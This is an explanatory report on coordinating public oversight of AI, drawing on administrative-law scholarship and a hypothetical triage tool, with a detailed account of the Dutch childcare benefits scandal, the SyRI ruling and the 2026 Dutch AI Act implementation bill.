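# How governments coordinate the oversight of AI: ministries, regulators, ethics bodies and data protection authorities

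## Which public bodies oversee AI, and why they need to work together

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that learn from data how to produce predictions, scores, text or decisions. Governments promote, buy and write rules for these systems and punish their misuse, but they rarely give all of this work to one organisation. A program that picks out suspicious tax returns may fall under tax law, data protection law, equality law and public purchasing rules, with a different public body in charge of each. Coordination means the arrangements through which these bodies share information, divide tasks or make joint decisions.

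The problem of divided oversight is older than AI. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the American law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012) describe how legislators routinely give several agencies overlapping or partial powers over one problem. Fifteen federal agencies are involved in American food safety. The average American law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to a count by Farhang and Yaver reported in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. AI adds to the problem because the same technique can be used in a hospital, a bank and a police station.

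International organisations argue that governments need institutions to coordinate AI oversight if people are to trust AI. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, describes governments' adoption of AI as often piecemeal and without robust arrangements for responsible use. That description is fair, but only evidence about results can show whether new institutions fix the problem.

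### The jobs and the bodies that hold them

Governing AI involves at least six jobs. A ministry for the economy, industry or digital affairs usually promotes the technology by funding research and attracting investors. Agencies of every kind use AI. Parliaments and ministries write the rules, and regulators add detail. Oversight bodies enforce the rules. They are public bodies with legal power to inspect an AI system, order changes to it, stop it or fine those responsible. Ethics councils give advice. National audit offices examine how ministries spent their money and ran their programmes, usually afterwards, and report to parliament.

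One body often holds two of these jobs, and some pairs conflict. A digital ministry that both promotes AI and writes the rules for it must restrain an industry whose growth it counts as its own success. Legislators sometimes separate functions to avoid such conflicts. In the United States, as Freeman and Rossi note, one agency sets and enforces workplace safety standards while a separate commission hears the cases against employers. More coordination is not always better, since closer cooperation between those two bodies would weaken the impartiality that Congress wanted.

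Data protection authorities and ethics advisory bodies are easy to confuse. A data protection authority enforces the law on personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. It handles complaints, demands documents and inspects organisations. In the European Union, it can also fine organisations and order them to stop using data. The law usually protects it from ministers' instructions. An ethics advisory body is a council or committee that gives non-binding advice. Its members can consider broader questions, such as whether a hospital should let software rank patients at all, but they generally cannot force anyone to hand over documents.

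Data protection authorities have legal powers that ethics councils lack. Italy, for example, banned ChatGPT in 2023 on the ground that it violated EU data protection law (Aaronson, 2024, *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*). The Italian authority, the Garante, later gave the chatbot's maker, OpenAI, thirty days to answer its findings. But these powers cover only personal data, and many countries have not built a strong authority. Aaronson cites research on 68 countries and the European Union between 2019 and 2022, which found that most protect particular kinds of data but are at an early stage in creating the institutions and enforcement to support those protections.

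### An invented example: a hospital triage tool

Suppose a public hospital buys software that ranks emergency department patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The supplier trained the software on ten years of hospital records, using doctors' decisions to admit patients as the measure of urgency. In those years doctors too often sent home patients who spoke the national language poorly, so the software ranks such patients as less urgent than they are.

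Each year 1,000 of the arriving patients are urgent cases. Of these, 900 speak the language well and 100 do not. The software correctly flags 855 of the 900 and 70 of the 100. Overall it finds 925 of the 1,000 urgent cases, or 92.5 per cent, which is above the 90 per cent that the regulator in this example requires. It misses 5 per cent of the urgent patients who speak the language well and 30 per cent of those who do not.

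Five public bodies have some responsibility for the tool.

| Body | What its staff can see | What it can do | What its staff are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | Waiting times, spending, national targets | Fund the tool or withdraw the money | How the ranking works |
| Medical device regulator | The supplier's technical file, overall test results, incident reports | Refuse or withdraw approval | Results by language group; changes the hospital makes later |
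| Data protection authority | Which records the software uses and who receives them | Order the hospital to stop using the data; fine it | Whether the ranking is medically right |
| Equality body | Complaints of discrimination | Investigate or support a legal case | Harm to patients who do not know that software ranked them |
| Procurement office | The contract, the price, the supplier's promises | Demand audit rights; end the contract | What happens after delivery |

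All five bodies can do their own jobs competently and still miss the error in this case, so the 30 per cent figure stays hidden. The device regulator has test results but no record of patients' languages. Officials at the equality body would know which comparison to ask for, but they have no scores to compare and may not know that the software exists. The hospital could link its interpreter bookings to the scores, but its lawyers advise against this because they fear that combining data on origin with health records would break data protection law.

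Another gap in oversight appears after approval. The following winter, the hospital raises the score at which a patient counts as urgent, to shorten the queue. The device regulator considers this hospital management, the ministry a clinical matter, and the procurement office closed its file months ago.

Freeman and Rossi distinguish four ways in which agencies share a field. Two agencies may do essentially the same job, as when two American agencies both enforce competition law. They may do similar jobs in neighbouring areas, as when one department inspects meat and poultry and another agency inspects most other food. They may have different missions but depend on each other for a task, like park managers and border police who work on the same stretch of frontier. Or each may have to approve a project, which gives every agency a veto. Duplicate work calls for a division of labour, while multiple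 vetoes call for a timetable and someone to settle disputes. The triage tool's problem is mainly that bodies with different missions depend on information they do not exchange.

### The tools for working together

A committee of ministers can settle disputes and commit money, but it meets rarely and its members seldom know the technical detail. A lead ministry can do more of the daily work, such as drafting plans, calling meetings and chasing late replies. The OECD and UNESCO's *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), which drew on a questionnaire to the G7 group of large advanced economies, found that some members share the task of coordination among several institutions, while others appoint one. Because the governments answered the questionnaire themselves, their replies are better evidence of what they have set up than of how well it works.

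A lead body needs some authority over the decision it coordinates. In 2005 the US Congress, frustrated by long delays to power lines crossing federal land, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006 that put the department in charge, but little changed, and applicants still went from one agency to the next. A new agreement in 2009 gave the lead to the departments that managed the land, or to the energy regulator for other projects. It also set deadlines and required a single shared record. Freeman and Rossi regard the second agreement as a real improvement.

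A forum of regulators does not change its members' legal powers. Members compare cases, agree on common guidance and warn each other of problems. The American Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010, brings agency heads together to look for dangers that spread across the whole financial system. Forums can also be very modest. One group of American officials had met over lunch for twenty-five years to exchange advice on making regulations, and Freeman and Rossi attribute its success to its informality and institutional memory. In *Foundations for the future*, a study of how to design AI institutions, Stix (2021) expects a coordinator to offer neutral ground and take routine work off its members. Stix also warns that larger groups take longer to reach a common understanding, and that the best-resourced participants may dominate the group's position. Stix had mainly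 international and European bodies in mind, but a national forum with one large regulator and six small ones faces the same risk.

A legal duty to consult can be almost empty or very strong. American law contains the whole range:

- The environmental regulator "may consult" other agencies about a pesticide, which it could probably do anyway.
- When the same regulator writes pesticide rules, it must ask two other departments for their opinions. If they reply in writing within thirty days, it must publish their comments together with its answer.
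- The energy regulator must follow other agencies' recommendations on a hydropower licence unless it finds that they conflict with the law, and it must publish its reasons.
- The interior department needs the environmental regulator's consent before it makes rules on coal mining waste.

The consequences of ignoring advice matter more than the wording of the duty to seek it. Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials before major actions that could harm protected species. In theory they can reject the advice, but doing so risks penalties and defeat in court, so the duty works almost as a veto. In the triage case, if the device regulator had to publish a reply to the equality body, it would have to either test the results by language or explain publicly why it had not.

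Most agencies prefer a lighter arrangement called a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement in which they set out who does what, often in fewer than ten pages. Courts generally cannot enforce it, the public may never see it, and a dissatisfied agency can defeat it by doing nothing. By 2010, American agencies had 71 agreements with one another on food safety, but experts still told the Washington Post that fragmentation weakened oversight.

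Sharing staff goes further, because people bring their knowledge with them. In 2010 the US defence and homeland security departments agreed to have senior officials work side by side on cybersecurity. Regulators that cannot each afford a machine learning specialist could share a team in the same way. Shared registers address a simpler problem, since oversight bodies cannot question a system they have never heard of. An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms and AI systems that government bodies use. It would at least let the equality body know about the triage tool, provided the hospital had entered it and kept the entry up to date.

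Agencies can also write a rule together. When the American environmental and road safety regulators set joint standards for vehicles, they formed joint technical teams and examined each other's models for estimating costs and benefits. Each agency kept its own model, but the road safety agency revised several parts of its model using the environmental agency's research. Federal auditors noted that the two had never worked so closely, after decades of keeping their distance.

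### Why agencies settle for avoiding each other

Members of a committee can coordinate in more or less ambitious ways. In the 1970s the German political scientists Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf studied federal ministries in Bonn and found a pattern that Scharpf called negative coordination. A ministry designs its own plan and then removes whatever another ministry might object to, because the cabinet is generally unwilling to act while ministries disagree. In positive coordination, which is more ambitious, the participants look together for the best overall solution and agree on how to share its costs and benefits.

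Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, put a number on the weakness of the negative kind. Suppose one body makes a proposal that suits it, and every other body is as likely to lose from the proposal as to gain. With *n* bodies, each holding a veto, the chance that all the others accept is

(1/2)^(n−1)

The chance is one in two with two bodies, one in four with three, and one in sixteen with the five bodies in the triage example. The actual odds should be better, because real agencies' preferences are not random and unrelated, but each additional veto still makes it harder to do anything new. Pure negative coordination also protects old decisions after circumstances have changed, because anyone who benefits from the existing arrangement can block its revision. This is awkward for software that its supplier may update several times a year.

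Positive coordination is hard because officials on an interdepartmental task force have to find a joint solution and bargain over who pays at the same time. They need to share what they know to do the first, but do better in the second by hiding it. In Scharpf and Mohr's computer simulation of several methods, one combination achieved fairly high gains with moderate effort. A small group worked closely together, then sought the consent of those outside it, compensating them if necessary. For AI, this suggests a working group of two or three regulators that consults the rest, rather than a group of twenty. No government has tested this approach in a trial, though.

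Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert, in *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems*, found that how well German working groups achieved positive coordination depended on their structure and on how the ministries negotiated. Scharpf (1993), in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, argued that negotiation achieves more within an existing hierarchy or a lasting network of cooperation than it does alone. A forum whose members can refer disputes to a higher authority, or expect to need each other's help in future, therefore has better prospects than one convened for a single meeting.

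### The case for institutions

The argument for coordinating and oversight institutions starts with the fact that each public body holds only part of the information. In the triage case, nobody could have found the error without combining the files, however carefully they read their own. Officials can share information voluntarily, and most joint policymaking among American agencies begins without a formal requirement. But voluntary exchange depends on an official suspecting that another body holds the missing information. A legal duty to share information, or a body that coordinates the others, makes the exchange less dependent on chance.

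When regulators enforce overlapping laws, a hospital can face conflicting demands. The equality body may want it to record patients' languages so that someone can check for discrimination, while the data protection authority may want it to hold less sensitive data. The hospital will tend to choose the course with less legal risk for itself, which may not be the safer one for patients. Overlap also lets organisations seek help from one regulator against another. Freeman and Rossi cite some accounts of the 2008 financial crisis in which banks approached sympathetic officials at one agency to counter a tougher regulator elsewhere. Regulators can remove much of that opportunity by giving a joint answer.

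An agency that runs an AI system may also have a motive not to check it closely, because it usually expects the system to bring lower staff costs, shorter queues or recovered money. Its managers may have promised those gains to a minister, and even honest managers can neglect a check that could take them away. The usual warnings are the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which governments wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people. The remedy is an independent checker that the agency cannot instruct, with its independence secured by law, budget and terms of appointment.

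Together, these steps support a duty to share information, a way of settling conflicts and an independent check, but they do not show that a country needs a new AI agency. Under a centralised model, one regulator supervises most uses of AI. Under a distributed model, existing regulators each supervise AI in their own sector, usually with one body coordinating them. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, treats the choice between joined and separate decision-making as a permanent question of balance, and the record of mergers supports that caution. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States combined more than forty agencies or parts of agencies in its Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over who investigated drug trafficking continued, and federal auditors warned of duplicated investigations and danger to officers. After a merger, disputes between agencies can continue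 between departments of one agency, where outsiders find them harder to follow.

### The case against

Coordination takes time from people who have other work. Consultation requires someone to read drafts and write comments, and a right of veto can lead to months of negotiation. For a small regulator with two AI specialists, a weekly forum takes up a lot of staff time. Freeman and Rossi answer that this burden should be compared with the consequences of contradictory rules, repeated work and failures that nobody caught, and that early effort can save money later. Their reasoning is sound where agencies share a problem, but it doesn't justify a committee that exists mainly to give the appearance of coordination.

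Sharing responsibility can also leave no one accountable. After a death in the triage queue, each of the five bodies could truthfully say it had done its part. An agency that expects others to share the blame has less reason to act, and the public finds it harder to know whom to hold to account. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that laws requiring agencies to coordinate may themselves make it less clear who is accountable within the executive. Naming one body to answer for the whole system helps, but only if that body can get what it needs from the others.

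Some critics doubt that governments need any new arrangement, since existing law and courts already cover AI. A hospital owes its patients the same care whether a nurse or a program ranks them, and the laws on discrimination, medical devices and personal data apply regardless of the technology. The Italian action against ChatGPT supports this view, because an existing authority used an existing law. Courts can also compel a government to disclose documents and obey a ruling, which an advisory committee cannot. But courts act only when someone brings a case, and a patient whom the triage software ranked too low may never learn that it exists. Even if that patient sued, one case would not reveal that the error was six times as common among people who spoke the language poorly. Judgments also often come years after the harm, so courts are a necessary backstop but detect problems too late.

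Some people object that overlap is useful, whereas officials tend to regard it as waste. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) gives the example of the Pentagon budgeting system introduced under Robert McNamara, which aimed to expose rival weapons projects and replace them with a single best solution. The political scientist Martin Landau attacked this way of thinking in 1969. He described an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft, and concluded that a commercial airliner is reliable because it is redundant. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors.

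Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of serious faults and their mistakes are independent. Both will miss the same fault only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But if the second reviewer only reads the first one's report, they will together still miss 20 per cent. Regulators can lose the benefit of a second check in the same way when they agree to save effort by relying on one test that the supplier ran. Friction between agencies can also be useful. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018), summarising work by the legal scholars Farber and O'Connell, reports that some conflicts between agencies help to prevent groupthink.

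Overlap provides no insurance when each body leaves the work to the other. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier studies for taking agencies' behaviour as given and so ignoring this kind of calculation. Jason Marisam, whom Freeman and Rossi also cite, considers neglect the most common outcome when two agencies receive the same task. Unlike the aircraft parts in Landau's example, officials can choose to do less because they have a backup. The sensible compromise is for public bodies to share their information freely while each is still required to reach and publish its own judgment.

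### Four questions for any country's arrangement

Organisation charts make national systems look more alike than they are. Four questions bring out the differences.

- Who could see the system? This depends on a legal right to the documents, data and results, and on having staff who can understand them.
- Who could stop it? A power that exists in law may still be one that nobody has used or could use in time.
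- Who was independent of its owner? A body whose budget or senior appointments depend on the ministry that bought the software is not, whatever its title.
- What does anyone know of the result? Useful evidence includes errors found, systems changed or withdrawn, and people compensated. Counts of meetings, strategies and published principles are evidence of activity.

Five bodies could each see part of the triage tool, and at least two could stop it. The data protection authority was independent of the hospital and the ministry, but it was examining whether records were used lawfully and had no reason to ask how many urgent patients the software had missed. Nobody had counted those patients, so there was nothing to report.

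## The Netherlands: the childcare benefits scandal and the algorithm coordinator that followed

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is one of Europe's best-documented cases of a government doing serious harm while using an algorithm to look for fraud. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax administration wrongly demanded childcare allowance back from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had made a small mistake or none. Several public bodies each had some of the information years before anyone stopped it. The Netherlands has since created a coordinator for algorithm oversight, a platform for digital regulators and a public register. It is also preparing a law that would divide the supervision of AI among ten authorities.

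### How the tax administration chose claims to check

Childcare allowance covers part of the cost of a nursery or childminder. Parents receive it in monthly advances, based on the income and hours of care they expect, and the benefits office of the tax administration settles the final amount after the year ends. Many payments need correcting even when everybody is honest, because incomes and working hours change.

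The office could not check every claim by hand, so from 2013 it used a risk classification model, a program that had learned from earlier claims which features tended to go with errors. Each month the model scored claims, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to a 2021 investigation by Amnesty International, officials were not told why a claim had scored highly. Parents therefore had to satisfy officials who did not know why the model had selected their claims.

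The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published its own investigation in July 2020. It found that the benefits office had broken the law on personal data in three ways:

- The office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it no longer needed. In May 2018 it still held such records on about 1.4 million people.
- It had used the fact that an applicant was or was not Dutch as one of the indicators in the risk model.
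- It had used applicants' nationality when it searched for organised fraud.

The AP judged the second and third practices discriminatory as well as unlawful. Foreign parents could qualify for the allowance if they lived in the country lawfully, so the office could have checked their residence status directly and did not need to include nationality in the model. A model trained on past checks may also treat foreign nationality as a sign of error if officials already looked harder at foreign parents and so found more of their mistakes.

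In December 2021 the AP fined the tax administration €2.75 million for these violations. In April 2022 it fined it another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist, on which tax officials had listed more than 270,000 people as possible fraudsters, often without telling them. The finance ministry paid both fines into the state's own treasury, so they probably had little financial effect. The published findings mattered more because they established what the tax administration had done with the data.

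### How a small mistake became a large debt

A high score only started a check. The size of the debt that followed depended on the law and how officials and judges interpreted it. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the benefits office reclaimed the entire allowance for the year.

In an invented example, a family had childcare costs of €12,000, covered by an allowance of €10,000 and a personal contribution of €2,000, but the parents could prove they had paid only €11,500. If the office had reduced the allowance in proportion to the proven costs, they would have kept €10,000 × 11,500/12,000, or about €9,583, and repaid about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would have had to repay the full €10,000, roughly 24 times as much.

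The way officials collected debts made matters worse. Parents could normally repay over 24 months. Officials refused a more lenient personal arrangement to anyone they had labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and Amnesty International found that they applied this label by default to debts above €3,000. A parent who owed €10,000 because of a missing receipt could therefore be put in the same category as a fraudster. Families built up debts of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes or jobs. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,100 children of affected parents who were living in foster or institutional care at some point between 2015 and 2020. When it later compared affected families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had raised the rate of such placements.

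The model affected who came under suspicion, but the recovery rules made the debts ruinous. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly without reducing anyone's debt. With proportionate recovery rules, the same biased model would still have given foreign parents more paperwork and worry, but would seldom have ruined them. Many of the worst-hit families also came under suspicion when a special anti-fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the allowances of the parents who used them, whatever each parent's score. Blaming the scandal on an algorithm therefore leaves out most of its causes.

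### Who could have stopped it

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax administration, warned in a memorandum that the benefits office had acted wrongly towards the parents in one of the agency investigations and should compensate them. Managers set the advice aside, and it became public only in 2020. Palmen had access to the files and understood the law, but she had no power over the memorandum's recipients.

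Five months later the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, reached a similar conclusion from outside. The August 2017 report covered 232 families who had used the same childminding agency and whose allowances the office had stopped in 2014. The ombudsman called their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. The ombudsman is independent of ministers but can only make recommendations, and the tax administration did not pay.

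The social affairs ministry was in charge of childcare policy, while the finance ministry oversaw the tax administration, which paid out and recovered the allowance. Finance staff heard the most about the debts, but softening the childcare law was largely up to social affairs, so neither ministry had to take responsibility for the whole problem.

The AP had the independence and legal powers that the ombudsman and the legal adviser lacked. But it began its investigation in 2019, after journalists had reported on the use of nationality, and published its findings more than a year after parents' cases had become national news. Its powers also covered only data processing, so it could forbid the use of nationality in the model but could not order the benefits office to reclaim €417 instead of €10,000.

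The courts could have done that. Parents had been bringing cases for years, and the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, repeatedly upheld the all-or-nothing rule. In October 2019 it changed course and ruled that the law left room for a proportionate reduction, although the text of the law had not changed. In a 2021 review, the division acknowledged that it had held on to the strict interpretation for too long. This is hard to explain as a failure of coordination, since the judges had the cases in front of them and full authority to decide them.

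Parliament had passed the law, and its members demanded a tougher approach to fraud after reporters revealed in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs had claimed Dutch allowances for people who did not live in the country. A few members, including Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, later did much to expose the results by repeatedly questioning ministers, who gave incomplete answers. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL also published what they found. A parliamentary committee held public hearings in November 2020 and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, on 17 December. It concluded that the benefits office had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also criticized ministers, parliament and the courts.

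A few days after the report, the government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won that election and led the next government. Political accountability came late and had limited consequences for him, but it did force the state to admit the wrong and compensate the victims.

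If Palmen's memorandum had reached the ombudsman or parliament in 2017, the parents might have been compensated sooner, so a duty to share such advice would have been useful. But it would probably not have been enough, because the ministry, the legislature and the highest court all supported the strict rule, and only the legislature and the court could remove it for everyone.

### The court that stopped SyRI

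A Dutch court did act against another anti-fraud system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), in the same period. SyRI let municipalities, the tax administration, benefit agencies and the labour inspectorate combine their data on the residents of a chosen area. Its 2014 legal basis covered 17 categories of data, including work, fines, debts, housing and benefits. A separate bureau replaced names with codes, linked the files and applied a risk model. It then restored the names of the people the model flagged, and analysts at the social affairs ministry decided which of them to report to the participating agencies as worth investigating.

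SyRI was itself a form of coordination, but its purpose was to inspect citizens, who had no comparable way to inspect the system. The Council of State had warned in its legislative advice that the list of data SyRI could process excluded hardly any personal data, but the rules took effect anyway.

Several civil rights organisations, a trade union and two writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could serve it, but objected that the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators to the public or the court. Outsiders could not verify how the model worked, and the people it selected were not automatically told. The judges also saw a danger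 of discrimination, because the agencies had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. Without access to the model, the judges could not establish whether discrimination had occurred.

The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. Oversight by the courts had mixed results here. The court stopped the system, when a regulator and an advisory body had only warned about it. But this took almost six years, and it required claimants with the money and persistence to sue over a system that most of its subjects knew nothing about. The ruling applied only to the SyRI legislation and did not restrict other kinds of data sharing. In 2024 parliament adopted a broader law on data sharing by public partnerships, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

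### A coordinator, a platform and a register

The AP began work as national coordinator for algorithm oversight in January 2023. The government created a separate unit for the task, now called the Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight, and gave it €1 million for 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026. The unit looks for risks that cut across sectors, helps regulators work together and explains what existing rules mean for algorithms. It publishes a twice-yearly report on the risks of AI and algorithms in the Netherlands.

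The unit can identify a wider range of problems than the AP could before, but it received no new power to inspect or stop an algorithm. If its staff find a problem with personal data, their colleagues elsewhere in the AP can use data protection law. If the problem concerns a medical device or a bank, they have to persuade another regulator to act.

Regulators had already begun to cooperate on their own initiative. In October 2021 the AP, the consumer and competition authority, the financial markets authority and the media regulator set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Platform. Its members keep their own powers but share knowledge, discuss cases where their laws overlap and have a working group on algorithms and AI.

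The government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Public bodies can use it to explain what an algorithm does, what data it uses and who is responsible for it. The cabinet asked ministries to enter their most important algorithms, but no general law required every public body to do so. A missing entry can mean that an organisation has no algorithm, has not yet registered one, or prefers not to draw attention to one.

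The new arrangements faced an early test in June 2023, when journalists reported that fraud checks by DUO, the agency that pays student grants, fell much more often on students with a migration background. The checks concerned the higher grant for students who live away from their parents. DUO's risk profile gave higher scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents. These features were more common among students with a migration background, although the profile did not include nationality or origin. The AP concluded in November 2024 that the method was discriminatory, and the government reserved €61 million to refund fines and reclaimed grants.

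The response was much quicker than in the childcare case. DUO stopped using the profile, the education minister apologised within a year and thousands of students were due refunds. But the profile had been in use since 2012, and reporters noticed the pattern before any regulator did. Removing nationality from the data, as the childcare scandal might suggest doing, would have made no difference.

### What the auditors found

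The Netherlands Court of Audit has provided the best evidence on how ministries and agencies handle their algorithms. In 2022 it examined nine algorithms, including one that the police used to predict where crime would occur. Three met all of its basic requirements. The other six failed at least one, such as protection against bias, control over an outside supplier or computer security.

In October 2024 the auditors published a much wider survey. Seventy organisations in central government reported 433 AI systems, some of which were still experiments. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used. Only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public register.

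The organisations reported these figures themselves, so the figures leave out any systems the organisations did not know they had. The low registration rate somewhat overstates the problem, because agencies would not be expected to register every abandoned experiment. But the gap is too large for experiments to explain. An equality body or a journalist who relied on the register two years after its launch would have missed nearly all of the government's AI.

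The digitalisation committee of the Senate (Eerste Kamer) questioned the government about the survey in February 2025 and received a reply in May, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025). In another exchange with the Senate, the government was asked whether it could force ministries and agencies to switch off undesirable AI systems. It did not claim that it could, and referred instead to the supervision it was still designing for the EU AI Act. The central government's chief information officer could monitor and coordinate, but had no clear power to act if a ministry reported a problem. The officer had asked ministries to report any banned practices by the end of January 2025 and their high-risk systems by February.

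### The draft law of April 2026

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires every member state to name market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on the market or in use and can impose penalties. The Dutch government asked the AP's coordination unit and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), an inspectorate within the economics ministry, to work out a plan with the other supervisors. In the final advice, RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (November 2024), the supervisors urged the government to allow and fund their preparations while it wrote the national law, because the EU's deadlines were already running.

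The cabinet took another 17 months to decide. It presented its choice to parliament on 20 April 2026 in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), saying it had largely followed the advice. It wanted organisations to deal with supervisors they already knew, and it gave areas without an obvious supervisor to the AP to avoid further fragmentation.

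| Proposed authority | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Data protection authority (AP) | Most banned practices and transparency duties; biometrics, education, employment, public benefits, emergency services and triage, police, migration, elections |
| RDI | Radio equipment; part of critical infrastructure |
| Transport and environment inspectorate | Pleasure boats, cableways; the rest of critical infrastructure |
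| Financial markets authority | Financial institutions, including credit scoring and insurance pricing |
| Central bank | Financial institutions, including credit scoring and insurance pricing |
| Food and consumer product authority | Toys, gas appliances, machines for consumers |
| Labour inspectorate | Lifts, pressure equipment, machines for professional use |
| Health inspectorate | Medical devices |
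| Procurator General at the Supreme Court | AI in most of the courts |
| President of the Council of State's judicial division | AI in that division |

The AP's share makes this system a mixture of the distributed and centralised models, although people often describe it as a system of ten sectoral authorities. The AP would supervise most of the sensitive uses of AI by government, such as a program that assessed people's right to a public benefit. The hospital triage tool from the earlier example could come under both the health inspectorate, because it is a medical device, and the AP, because it ranks emergency patients. The AI Act would also give the country's equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a right to documents about high-risk systems where it needs them for its work, which would close part of the gap in that example.

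The draft law, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, would give supervisors considerable enforcement powers. They could fine offenders, order changes and charge the costs of supervision to the companies concerned. They could also obtain access to an AI system under a false identity, provided they wrote a report afterwards, and enter a home with a judge's permission. The two judicial supervisors would not have these powers. The president of the Council of State's division would in effect oversee AI at the president's own court without being able to fine it. There is a good reason for this, since EU law forbids supervision that would interfere with judges' independence, but it leaves the courts largely responsible for supervising themselves.

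#### What the two coordinators could do

Under the bill, the AP and the economics minister would jointly coordinate national supervision, with the RDI doing the work on the minister's behalf. They would help the other authorities build expertise and could provide shared technical facilities. All the national authorities would have to sign and publish a cooperation protocol, with agreements on interpreting the Act's terms as consistently as possible. The RDI would be the contact point for the European Commission and for anyone with questions.

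The provisions on information sharing are weaker. The authorities may give each other information that is necessary for their work under the AI Act. This removes one common excuse for withholding a file, but it does not require them to share. The chapter on coordination also does not allow either coordinator to overrule another authority or decide which one should lead a case.

Members of parliament quickly noticed this. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a collection of written questions from five parties in the lower house, the right-wing party JA21 asked how the AP and RDI could enforce coordination and who would settle disputes over overlapping powers. The liberal VVD thought the cabinet had described its choice to spread supervision without giving reasons. The Christian Democrats asked how people would find the right supervisor and whether the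 AP could handle so many new tasks.

Independence is another difficulty. The bill assigns the RDI's tasks to "Our Minister" of economic affairs, who is also responsible for helping Dutch businesses grow. The minister could issue policy rules on how the AP applies the chapters about innovation and cooperation, though not for AI used in areas such as policing and migration. Sharing its task with a ministry helps the coordinator when money or a cabinet decision is needed, but it also brings back the mix of promotion and restraint that legislators sometimes try to avoid.

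The cabinet wants to separate AI supervision from data protection within the AP. One board member, who could not be the chair, would be responsible for AI, and no decision under the AI law would be valid without that member's vote. The staff for each area would work in separate parts of the organisation and share only support services. This would give AI supervision an identifiable head and prevent privacy cases from crowding it out. It may also recreate within the AP the kind of separation that the coordination unit was supposed to help regulators overcome. A discriminatory benefits model, for example, would raise questions for both sides.

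#### Where the law stands

Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the AP, welcomed the proposal in Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol* and said that the cabinet had adopted almost all of the two supervisors' advice. The public could comment until 1 June 2026, according to Digital Government's *Consultation on AI Act implementation bill now open* (2026). The EU deadline for naming authorities was 2 August 2025, but on 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how member states carry out the Act, still placed the Netherlands among the countries with only "partial clarity".

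Officials in the economics ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering planned to bring the bill back to the cabinet around the summer, before sending it to the Council of State for advice. Both houses of parliament must then approve it. The cabinet told parliament in April that it accepted the delay so that the law could be designed carefully, and that negotiations in Brussels would probably postpone some of the Act's duties anyway. Companies and public bodies must obey those duties from the dates in the EU Act, even if the Dutch law isn't ready. But the ten authorities receive their formal task and powers only when the Dutch law takes effect. Until then, the AP can act against the misuse of personal data by an AI system, much as it did in the childcare case, but not against other breaches of the AI Act.

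A lack of money could delay the bill further, because the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat wrote that it could go to parliament only once the whole plan had funding. In April the authorities were still working out what they would need, and the ministry had not said whether they would receive extra money or have to shift it from other work. There seems to be little room for shifting money in 2027, when the AP is to receive €56.8 million, €3.1 million or about 5 per cent less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). On 17 November 2026 three members of the lower house proposed a motion, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig* (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026), which stated that the government had reserved no money for adequate supervision from 2028. It asked the government to find out what the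 authorities need and to report back before the spring budget of 2027.

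## Australia: the Robodebt scheme and the rules adopted after it

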